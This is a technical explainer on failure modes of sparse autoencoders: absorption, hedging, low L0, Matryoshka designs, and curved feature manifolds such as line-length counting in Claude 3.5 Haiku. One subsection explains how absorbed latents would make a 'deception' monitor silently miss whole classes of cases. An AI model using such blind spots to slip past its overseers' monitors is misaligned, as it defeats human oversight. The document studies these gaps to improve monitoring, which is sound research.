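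Neither of these detects "starts with L" on its own, but each has an accurate label, and an analyst who wants the general feature can combine them. (In the later section on adding 36 and 59, researchers group latents by hand.) The gap in latent 6510 is harder to deal with because the labels don't show that 6510 misses "short" or that the "short" latent also supplies the first letter.

To tell splitting from absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers on one latent, then two, and so on. For the letter L, the second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. They count a latent as part of a split if it adds more than 0.03. An absorbing latent such as "short" adds much less because it helps with only one of the many words that start with S.

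Jin and colleagues are more critical of splitting, arguing that it hides the general concept the model actually uses and wastes latents on variations of concepts the dictionary already has.

### How common it is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first find the main latents for a letter, including any splits. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents, and estimate the effect of ablating each of the other latents. A word counts as absorbed if the largest effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0 and the latent responsible has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

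"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller set trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0, and varied widely between letters. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not remove the problem.

These rates are probably too low. The method misses words for which several latents share the absorbed direction, and words on which the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating anything at the original word has little effect.

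*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, replaces the ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. It adds up the contributions of the main latents and the other latents along the probe's direction, and the score is the other latents' share of the total. If the main latents contribute 2 for a word and the others contribute 6, the word's score is 6/8 = 0.75. The original method would ignore this word because a main latent is still active.

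The new score doesn't test whether the model uses what the other latents contribute. At the default settings, it also counts every other latent with a positive contribution, so some of the score may come from directions that overlap with the probe by chance.

Karvonen and colleagues applied the test to seven SAE designs. Absorption grew with the number of latents in all of them, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE, which requires small subsets of its latents to rebuild the activation on their own. The next section describes this design and its drawbacks.

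The word "absorption" also has a second meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for dictionaries that keep only a parent latent and lose the latents for its children. Suppose k children are active at once, each differs from the parent by a component of length α, and every active latent costs λ. Using one parent latent costs λ + α²k, and using k child latents costs λk, so the parent alone is at least as cheap when

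λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

When only one child is active, as with the single word "short", using the parent alone never gives a lower loss. The formula therefore describes a different failure from the one in latent 6510, where the child latent fires and the parent latent does not.

### Newer dictionary designs

An absorbing latent's direction overlaps with its parent's (their cosine similarity is 0.71 in the example with s and h), so several designs penalise latents with similar directions. OrtSAE bases the penalty on the directions alone, while C2R, from Jin and colleagues, gives it more weight when the latents are strongly active across a batch of training examples. Jin and colleagues compared OrtSAE and C2R with Matryoshka SAEs and Batch TopK, a standard design that limits the average number of active latents, here to 100 per token. They measured how often a letter's general latents failed to fire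 when a latent for the specific word was present.

| Design | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | Qwen3-8B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

All three alternatives reduced absorption on every model, but none eliminated it. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest absorption scores on Gemma and Llama but reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately. The gap between OrtSAE and C2R on Gemma is within the uncertainty over five training runs. Training for longer is unlikely to help, since a Batch TopK SAE trained on twice as much text scored 0.215 on Gemma.

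Qwen's SAEs may still show absorption despite their low scores, because the test covers only first letters. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that such tests assume the model represents the chosen concept robustly. They saw quite different patterns in the smaller Pythia-160M and suggest that it represents concepts such as spelling more weakly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts in GPT-2, but most published comparisons still rely on spelling.

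It is also unclear how small a difference in these scores is meaningful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six SAEBench tests and concluded that two should not be used to evaluate SAEs. On several tests, which of four similar SAEs scored best depended on the random seed used in training. Chanin left out the absorption test because it is meant to diagnose one specific failure, not measure overall quality, so nobody has checked its reliability in the same way.

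### What a silent latent tells a monitor

If latent 6510 fires, the word very probably starts with S, but the word may still start with S when the latent doesn't fire. This asymmetry matters for anyone using a single latent as a warning sign. Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where a latent would have to track the property fully.

Suppose a monitor is built on a latent labelled "deception", in a dictionary that also has a latent for fake invoices. If the fake-invoice latent has absorbed the "deception" latent, the monitor will consistently miss fake invoices. Reading the texts that activate the "deception" latent would not reveal this, because they would all be cases of deception. The analyst would need labelled examples that happened to include fake invoices.

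Interventions can fail for the same reason. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma name the wrong first letter by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and raising the latent for another letter to its usual strength. This often worked with the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, but results for individual words varied widely around the average, with some edits succeeding completely and others having no effect. Absorption would produce such failures, because setting an already inactive latent to zero changes nothing, but there may be other causes.

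The child's label is incomplete too. Steering latent 1085 upward to make a text mention shortness also strengthens "starts with S". Someone tracing how the model spells "short" would find a connection from a latent about the word's meaning to the letter S, but not the general spelling feature that the model uses for other words.

One reply is that absorption loses no information. In the example, the merged latent writes s + h, which includes the full S direction, so the latents' contributions along s still add up to the correct value of 1 for each of "sun" and "short". A probe trained directly on the activations can also detect the property. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, the probes had higher F1 scores than the best single latents from any of the SAEs. On this view, the mistake is expecting a single latent to work as a classifier.

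For first letters this reply is convincing, and a probe is the better monitor. But both remedies require knowing the S direction, which Chanin and colleagues got from labelled words. SAEs are attractive largely because they can find features that nobody has thought to label. For deception, reliable labels are hard to get, and a probe trained on poor ones could also miss cases.

Researchers may be able to find some of the gaps without labels. In the example, the parent latent's decoder direction is s but its encoder direction is s − h, so the encoder has a negative component along the child's direction. Chanin and colleagues suggest searching real SAEs for this mismatch, and perhaps using it to identify which features are parents of which. They caution that encoders and decoders may also differ for other reasons.

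## Too few latents for correlated features: how one latent comes to mix two

Absorption gets worse as an SAE gains latents, but a smaller SAE can cause a different problem. It lacks latents for many of the features in its data, and training can lower the reconstruction loss by mixing pieces of the missing features into the latents that exist. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this problem hedging in *Feature Hedging*. It can affect any features that are correlated, positively or negatively.

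### One latent and two features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso started with a one-latent SAE and data with two features. The features have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1, and each is either absent or present at strength 1. The first feature occurs in 25% of samples. Ideally, the latent would represent only the first feature.

Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 exactly when the first feature is present. The SAE also adds the decoder's constant, b, on every sample, so b is its whole output when the first feature is absent. A fixed guess has the lowest squared error when it equals the average of what it predicts. So b should contain f₂ in proportion to how often the second feature occurs when the first is absent, and the latent should add the difference between b and the average input when the first is present.

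| Relation between the features | Second occurs when first is present | Second occurs when first is absent | Best amount of f₂ in the latent | What the trained latent contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | f₁ |
| hierarchical | 20% | never | +0.2 | f₁ plus some f₂ |
| positively correlated | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | f₁ plus some f₂, if the sparsity penalty was weak |
| anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | f₁ minus some f₂ |

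The trained SAEs followed this pattern. With independent features, the latent was correct, and b contained f₂ at a strength of 0.2. In the hierarchical case, the latent's f₂ component was about a quarter the size of its f₁ component in both the encoder and the decoder.

The amount in the last row is negative because b adds some f₂ to every sample. When the first feature is present, the second is less common, so b adds too much f₂ and the latent subtracts the excess. Steering this latent upward would therefore push the second feature down, although a label based on the latent's inputs would include only the first.

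A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only for positively correlated features. In that case, an encoder that responds to f₂ also makes the latent fire on samples that contain only f₂, which increases the penalty. In a hierarchy, f₂ never occurs alone, and with anti-correlated features, the encoder's negative f₂ component doesn't make the latent fire more often. Adding a second latent let the SAE recover both features when they were positively or negatively correlated, but in a hierarchy it leads to absorption.

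### Why the mixed latent has the lower error

The hierarchical case can be solved exactly. Suppose the first feature, "starts with S", occurs alone with probability 0.3 and together with the second, "short", with probability 0.1. The single latent is a unit vector at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂. It reads and writes along this same direction, without constants, so its strength is the dot product of that direction with the activation.

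| Features present | Probability | Latent's strength | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| first only | 0.3 | cos θ | sin²θ |
| both | 0.1 | cos θ + sin θ | 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ |
| neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The expected squared error is

E(θ) = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The slope of the error is 0.3 sin 2θ − 0.2 cos 2θ, which is zero when tan 2θ = 2/3, so θ is about 17 degrees. The mixed latent at this angle has an error of about 0.070, which is lower than the correct latent's error of 0.100 at θ = 0.

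At 17 degrees, the latent's direction is roughly 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂. When a word starts with S but isn't "short", the reconstruction wrongly includes 0.28 of the "short" direction. When the word is "short", it includes 0.36 of that direction, while the correct latent would include none. For small angles, the error that mixing adds in the first case grows with θ², and the error it removes in the second grows with θ, so a little mixing always reduces the average error, however rarely the two features occur together.

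More frequent co-occurrence makes the mixing worse. Swapping the two probabilities gives tan 2θ = 6 and a best angle of about 40 degrees, close to an equal mixture. Adding a sparsity penalty hardly changes the best angle in either case.

This resembles the small autoencoders that merged "December" with "Christmas", except that the network itself merged those words. In this case the two features are perpendicular in the activations, and only the analyst's dictionary mixes them.

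### Hedging in language models

Nobody knows which features a language model's SAE is missing, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging by adding latents. If an existing latent contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with an unexpanded copy, on the same text. For each original latent, they took the difference between its decoder directions in the two SAEs and measured how much of it lay in the space spanned by the new latents. They then subtracted the amount that 64 random directions would capture. The average over the original latents is the hedging degree, and a value above zero means more hedging than noise would produce.

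The tests covered SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The hedging degree fell as SAEs grew wider but never reached zero, and it was far higher at 4,096 latents and below. It depends on how many latents the analyst adds, so it is better for comparing SAEs than for judging how wrong one latent is. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 500 times as many latents as the widest one tested.

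Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it came to fire on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. Among the existing latents, number 3094 lost the largest component along the new latent's direction. Latent 3094 fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use mainly to link CSS files but also for other things, such as icons. Before the addition, "rel" would have been a reasonable label for latent 3094, but its direction also had a CSS component.

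Hedging and absorption can affect the same pair of features, and they differ as follows:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | the pressure for few active latents | the reconstruction loss |
| Latents available | one for each feature | none for one of the features |
| Relation needed | hierarchy, in the clearest cases | any correlation |
| More latents | make it worse | make it better |
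| Effect on the general latent | its encoder changes, its decoder stays correct | its encoder and decoder change together |

The last row matters for detecting hedging. Zhang and colleagues compared encoder and decoder directions for the main latents of 50 families of concepts in Pythia-160M. They found a mean cosine similarity of 0.94 and concluded from this that hedging did not explain an unexpected result in their absorption tests. But a latent that hedges in the way Chanin and colleagues describe would also have matching directions, so the comparison is better evidence against absorption than against hedging.

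### When too few latents can be active

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if its L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with five features, each present 40% of the time, for an average of two at once. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered every feature. They then started another SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, they picked up a negative component.

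Negative correlations could be a large problem in language, where most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Nobody reading the texts that activate this latent would notice this, since they don't mention Harry Potter. But steering with the latent would also push the model away from Harry Potter.

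In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50. With an L0 of 18, some latents became mixtures but many stayed correct, while with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. The SAE with an L0 of 5 nevertheless had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than a dictionary of the 50 correct directions limited to the same L0 (4.88).

This result undermines a common way of comparing SAE designs: plotting reconstruction quality against L0 and preferring the design that reconstructs better. When L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary reconstructs worse than one that mixes features. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the mixed dictionaries explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one.

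To find a suitable L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the dot product of each activation with every latent's decoder direction. In a good dictionary, most of these values should be near zero, because most latents stand for features that are absent. A latent that mixes many features gives a sizeable value whenever any of them is present. They rank the values and take the one about halfway down the list, where a good dictionary should give almost zero. They then train SAEs at many settings of L0 and choose the one that makes this value smallest. On the 50-feature data, this method gave the correct L0 of 11.

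On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it gave an L0 of roughly 200–250. SAEs in that range also did best when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a few latents at a time to classify texts across more than 100 tasks. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100. The SAE in which latent 6510 misses "short" also had an L0 below 100, although they did not test its layer.

The method is better at ruling out low L0 values than at choosing among high ones. On layer 5 of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat above an L0 of about 200, and its lowest point was in that flat part. There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, so the setting was probably too low for some and too high for others.

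Starting training with a high L0 is safer. On the toy data, the SAE recovered the features when L0 started too high and fell to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 started too low and rose to 11.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE is designed to keep general latents intact as the dictionary grows. Its latents have a fixed order, and it is trained to reconstruct the activation x using only the latents in each of several nested groups: the first few thousand, a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. The loss is the sum of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² over the group sizes m, where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B.

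This design penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest group has a latent for "starts with S", and the latent for "short" comes later. The activation for "short" is s + h, where s and h are the perpendicular directions from the previous section. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire, the smallest group misses both directions and has a squared error of 2. If it fires, the group misses only h and has an error of 1. A standard SAE's loss wouldn't include this difference, because it measures only the error of the full reconstruction.

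At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE, compared with 0.49 for a Batch TopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE kept both a general latent for female words and a separate latent for "Lily", without the gap that appeared in a standard SAE.

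But the smallest group is itself a narrow SAE with no latent for "short", so it can reduce its error below 1 by tilting "starts with S" towards h, as in the calculation with θ. Matryoshka SAEs therefore reduce absorption but cause more hedging in their most general latents, which the design is meant to protect. This affects tools that researchers use now. Bolik and colleagues note that the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models use a Matryoshka loss.

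Absorption gives the general latent's encoder a negative component of the specific feature and hedging gives it a positive one, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two errors cancel. They multiplied the loss of each smaller group by a weight, where 0 gives a standard SAE and 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. When the children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's samples, no single weight suited all three. The best compromise, 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common one.

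On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five groups and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. This weighting did better than either standard design on three kinds of test, including classifying texts with a single latent. Higher weights did better on another test, which measures how well an SAE separates concepts that occur together, and the researchers could not explain why. They suggest learning a separate balance for each latent but have not tried it.

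### Red triangles and the question of true features

Hedging and absorption are errors only if there is a correct set of features to compare the latents with. In toy data the experimenter chooses that set, but it may not be possible to tell from the activations which set was chosen.

Suppose a network stores colour along one axis, with red at +1 and blue at −1, and shape along another, with triangle at +1 and square at −1. If every input has one colour and one shape, the activations are four points at the corners of a square. An SAE could use four latents along the axes, for "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square". Two of them fire on each input, with a total strength of 2. Or it could use four latents along the diagonals, for "red triangle", "red square", "blue triangle" and "blue square". One fires on each input, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both versions rebuild the activations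 exactly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the combinations, so training favours them.

This may not be a mistake. Another network could store four unrelated features along the diagonals, with only one active at a time, and produce the same four points. Since an SAE is trained only on activations, it couldn't distinguish the two networks. "Red" and "triangle" are the true features only because the person who made the example started from them.

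The objection is weaker if colours and shapes also occur alone, because "red" then explains some inputs that no combination can. Even so, an SAE with eight latents would have the lowest penalty if it learned the four combinations as well as the four single features. An analyst could also look beyond the activations to how later layers use them. If a later layer responds to red in the same way whatever the shape, the network treats "red" as a unit, and a dictionary without it leaves out part of how the network works.

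Some latents in language-model SAEs look like combinations of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAEs had missed information, while others repeated or combined what the smaller SAEs already had. They doubt that a larger SAE would reach a final list of features, and advise choosing a size to suit the task. The size of the second SAE was also a choice, so the split doesn't show that "scientist" is indivisible.

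Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They draw on a theorem about dictionaries in which no two different combinations of at most k latents give the same activation. If two such dictionaries both reconstruct sufficiently varied data exactly, using k latents at a time, they must be the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. In practice, TopK SAEs trained separately on Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents, with averages of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. On synthetic data with ten times as many features as latents, similarity between runs fell to 0.60.

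Agreement between runs makes a latent more useful, but it doesn't show that the latent is correct. In the example with "starts with S" and "short", the error has a single minimum at 17 degrees, so every successful run would find the same wrong direction. In the example with colours and shapes, every run limited to one active latent would find the same four combinations.

Disagreement between runs isn't conclusive either. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in some models a single direction accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. Each run rebuilds this direction from a different set of latents, which then rank among the most important. When they removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, two runs shared 73–99.5% of their top 50 latents, up from 4–39.5%. Much of the earlier disagreement in those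 models therefore came from one direction and is weak evidence about whether the remaining features have a unique description.

### Tests with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids the question of whether true features exist by using synthetic data built from them. The data has 16,384 features with known directions, including hierarchies and correlations, and the paper recommends testing SAEs that have only 4,096 latents. Strengthening the correlations raised the variance that the SAEs explained but slightly lowered their accuracy at detecting individual features, as expected from hedging. Matryoshka SAEs detected features best, with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on labelled data. Because every feature is a direction by construction, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the remaining errors to the SAEs and how they are trained.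 They treat hedging as a problem for future designs to solve.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a different ranking on the same benchmark, based on how closely learned directions matched the true ones. With 100 latents active at a time, plain TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test, scored 0.83, Batch TopK scored 0.49, and Matryoshka came last with 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared directions but found Matryoshka ahead of Batch TopK, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the conflict. The higher L0 may account for some of the difference, since they kept it between 15 and 45, close to the true value of 34. But Matryoshka also came last in the *Sanity Checks* test at an L0 of 20.

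## Counting characters in a line: features best read as a family

The synthetic features in the last section were built as single directions. Language models also represent quantities, such as dates and counts, along curves that span several dimensions, which researchers call feature manifolds. A dictionary covers such a curve with many latents, each responding to a short stretch of it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues follow several of these curves through a complete task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model.

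### Deciding when to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of fixed width. To predict such text, a model has to detect when the next word won't fit on the line. A person can see this on the page, but the model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths in characters.

In the study's main example, the lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line so far has 42. The likely continuation, " aluminum.", needs ten characters, but only eight are left. Haiku gives a newline a probability of 0.79. To test this more widely, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

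### Ten latents on one curve

Gurnee and colleagues searched a dictionary of ten million latents for those whose activity depended most on the number of characters since the last newline, and found ten. Each fires over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap, so two latents are active for most counts. For example, one fires at roughly 35–55 characters and another at roughly 45–65. The ranges get wider further along the line.

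They then averaged the model's layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lie in order along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. Rebuilding the activations from the ten latents alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

A single direction is a poor way to store the character count, even though a linear probe can predict the count with an R² of 0.985. If the model stored the count as a distance along one direction, either the activation for a count of 150 would be enormous or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. Using 150 perpendicular directions would take up far too many dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps the activations similar in length and still separates the counts.

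Representing many counts in a few dimensions makes their directions interfere. Directions for nearby counts overlap strongly. As the counts get further apart, the dot product of their directions becomes negative, then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues show that this pattern appears whenever many points on a curve have to fit into a few dimensions. The overlap between neighbours is also informative, because it reflects that 48 is close to 49.

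### Reading a count from two latents

Suppose latent A rises steadily from 0 at 35 characters to 1 at 45, then falls back to 0 at 55. Latent B follows the same pattern ten characters later.

| Characters in the line | Latent A ("35–55 characters") | Latent B ("45–65 characters") |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 52 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 55 | 0 | 1 |

Both labels are correct at 48 and at 52, and together they place the count between 45 and 55. The exact value depends on the ratio of the activations:

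(0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 55) / (0.7 + 0.3) = 48

This number isn't in either latent's label, and describing either latent more carefully wouldn't reveal it. Doubling both activations leaves the ratio unchanged, so the count is still 48. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the overall size of the activations as the model's confidence in its estimate.

Intervening on one latent also has a different effect from what its label suggests. If we ablate B at 48 characters, only A remains, which alone stands for 45. The model still has a count, but it is three too low. If we instead steer B from 0.3 to 0.7, the two latents become equal and the count moves to 50.

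The real latents have smoother profiles, and sometimes three are active at once, but the principle is the same. Apart from reconstruction error, we can describe the count either as the strengths of ten latents or as one position on a curve.

### How the model builds the count and compares it with the width

Attention heads perform most of this computation. A head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.

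To build the count, several heads in the first layer attend to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spread their attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough token count, which the heads convert to characters using an average of about four per token and a correction for long and short tokens. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97.

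The model stores the width of earlier lines at their newline tokens, on a second curve with its own family of latents. It has to compare the two curves. If the count and the width were plain numbers along one direction, a head could only multiply them. A count of 45 would score 45 × 50 = 2,250 in a 50-character line and 45 × 100 = 4,500 in a 100-character line, although only the first line is nearly full.

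On a circle, the head can use a rotation. Put each count i and each width k at an angle of 2 degrees per character, and let the head turn the count forward by five characters. The dot product is then

cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

The score is 1 for a count of 45 in a 50-character line and −0.17 for the same count in a 100-character line. It is highest when five characters are left, whatever the line width.

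Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. Before a head's matrices act on them, the directions for a count and an equal width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. One such head gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but several heads with different offsets together give a distinct output for each distance from the end of the line.

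If the width had ten latents, as the count does, the same comparison would involve 100 pairs of latents, each with its own connection strength through the head. A reader could have all 100 correct numbers and still not see that they describe one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax".

### Predicting the newline

Whether to break a line depends on both the characters remaining and the length of the next word. With eight characters left, "tin" fits but "aluminum" doesn't, because the space before the word also counts. Late in the model, Haiku represents these two quantities, using its predicted next word, along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary in three dimensions predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.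 Some of the error comes from cases where Haiku predicted a different next word.

The attribution graph for the "aluminum" example shows this step with individual latents. A latent for approaching the end of the line and a latent for saying "aluminum" both feed a third latent, which raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". The end-of-line latent fires regardless of the next word's length, while the third latent fires only if the word is too long to fit. The label "near the end of the line" is therefore accurate for the first latent, but it isn't enough to predict whether the model will break the line.

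### Interventions and visual illusions

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by ablating the few dimensions that contain it. This greatly worsened predictions when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. They also replaced the part of the activation in the six-dimensional space with the average for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line. Similar edits to the model's representation of the number of characters remaining, in a two-dimensional space, changed the newline prediction too.

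They then looked for text that would make the counting heads miscount. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@", which appear in listings of code changes, where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the newline. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line disrupted the newline prediction.

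Of 180 two-character sequences tested, most lowered the newline's probability moderately and left it as the top prediction. A few, mostly sequences used in code or as separators, lowered it sharply, and these tended to be the ones that drew the heads' attention away. The model was also misled when asked directly which of two lines was shorter. A label such as "width of the previous line" may therefore be accurate on ordinary prose but wrong on text containing "@@".

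### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had already found simpler curves. They grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of the groups produced circles or arcs along which the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century appeared in order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

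A feature with several dimensions is irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle can't be split into independent parts because its two coordinates constrain each other. For example, if the cosine of an angle is 1, its sine must be 0.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also had the circles but got only 8 questions about days and 10 about months right, so having a circle does not mean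 a model can calculate with it.

Even a model that reads the starting month from a circle may do the calculation elsewhere. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B which month is six months after August. The model added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 to February, rather than going round the circle. When they copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The intervention by Engels and colleagues is compatible with this finding, because changing the starting month would change the answer under either method. The later section on adding 36 and 59 covers how models add numbers.

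### Steering along a curve

Ordinary steering moves the activation in a straight line. Tuesday and Friday are three of seven steps apart on the circle of weekdays, or 154 degrees. Halfway along the line, the activation is only cos 77° = 0.22 of the radius from the centre, so it barely indicates any day.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight paths with paths along a curve fitted through the days' average activations in Llama 3.1 8B. The probability moved smoothly from each day to the next along the curve, but it jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight paths, where unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

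They also measured how far the model's natural output probabilities differ between each pair of values, and compared these differences with distances in the activations:

| Quantity | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related benefit for a model estimating the mean and spread of a list of numbers. Steering the mean in a straight line also increased the spread, while steering along the curve left it roughly unchanged. The experiments covered only numerical settings.

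But a smooth path doesn't show that every point on it has a meaning. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) point out that Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, close to the output. Steering at layer 2 instead hardly changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states.

Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the activation towards Tuesday, which suggested that positions between days represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found that these shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44–60 degrees between neighbouring days, and that phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one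 to two hours. After Gupta and colleagues corrected for the effect of context, the activations in ordinary web text also formed seven clusters.

Seven separate labels may therefore describe the days better than a position on a circle. Word statistics can produce a circle whether or not the model uses it (see the earlier section on December and Christmas). The case for a continuous reading is stronger for character counts, because text contains lines of every length and replacing one count with another changes where the model breaks the line. Gupta and colleagues did not test counts, and they note that days may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven.

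### Dictionaries that learn groups of directions

If a quantity lies on a curve, an analyst using a standard SAE has to find out which latents belong together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curve. A few latents can span the whole curve and fire together everywhere on it, each latent can cover a separate stretch, or many latents can overlap irregularly. Across five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B, they mostly found irregular overlap. When the quantity was the calendar year, some latents responded to the last digit and fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

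This makes the groups harder to find. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed to recover the groups in tests on colours, days and temperatures. They had more success measuring which latents fire together or exclude one another, and this also led them to an unexpected curve for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still regard grouping after training as a workaround, partly because some latents respond to several things.

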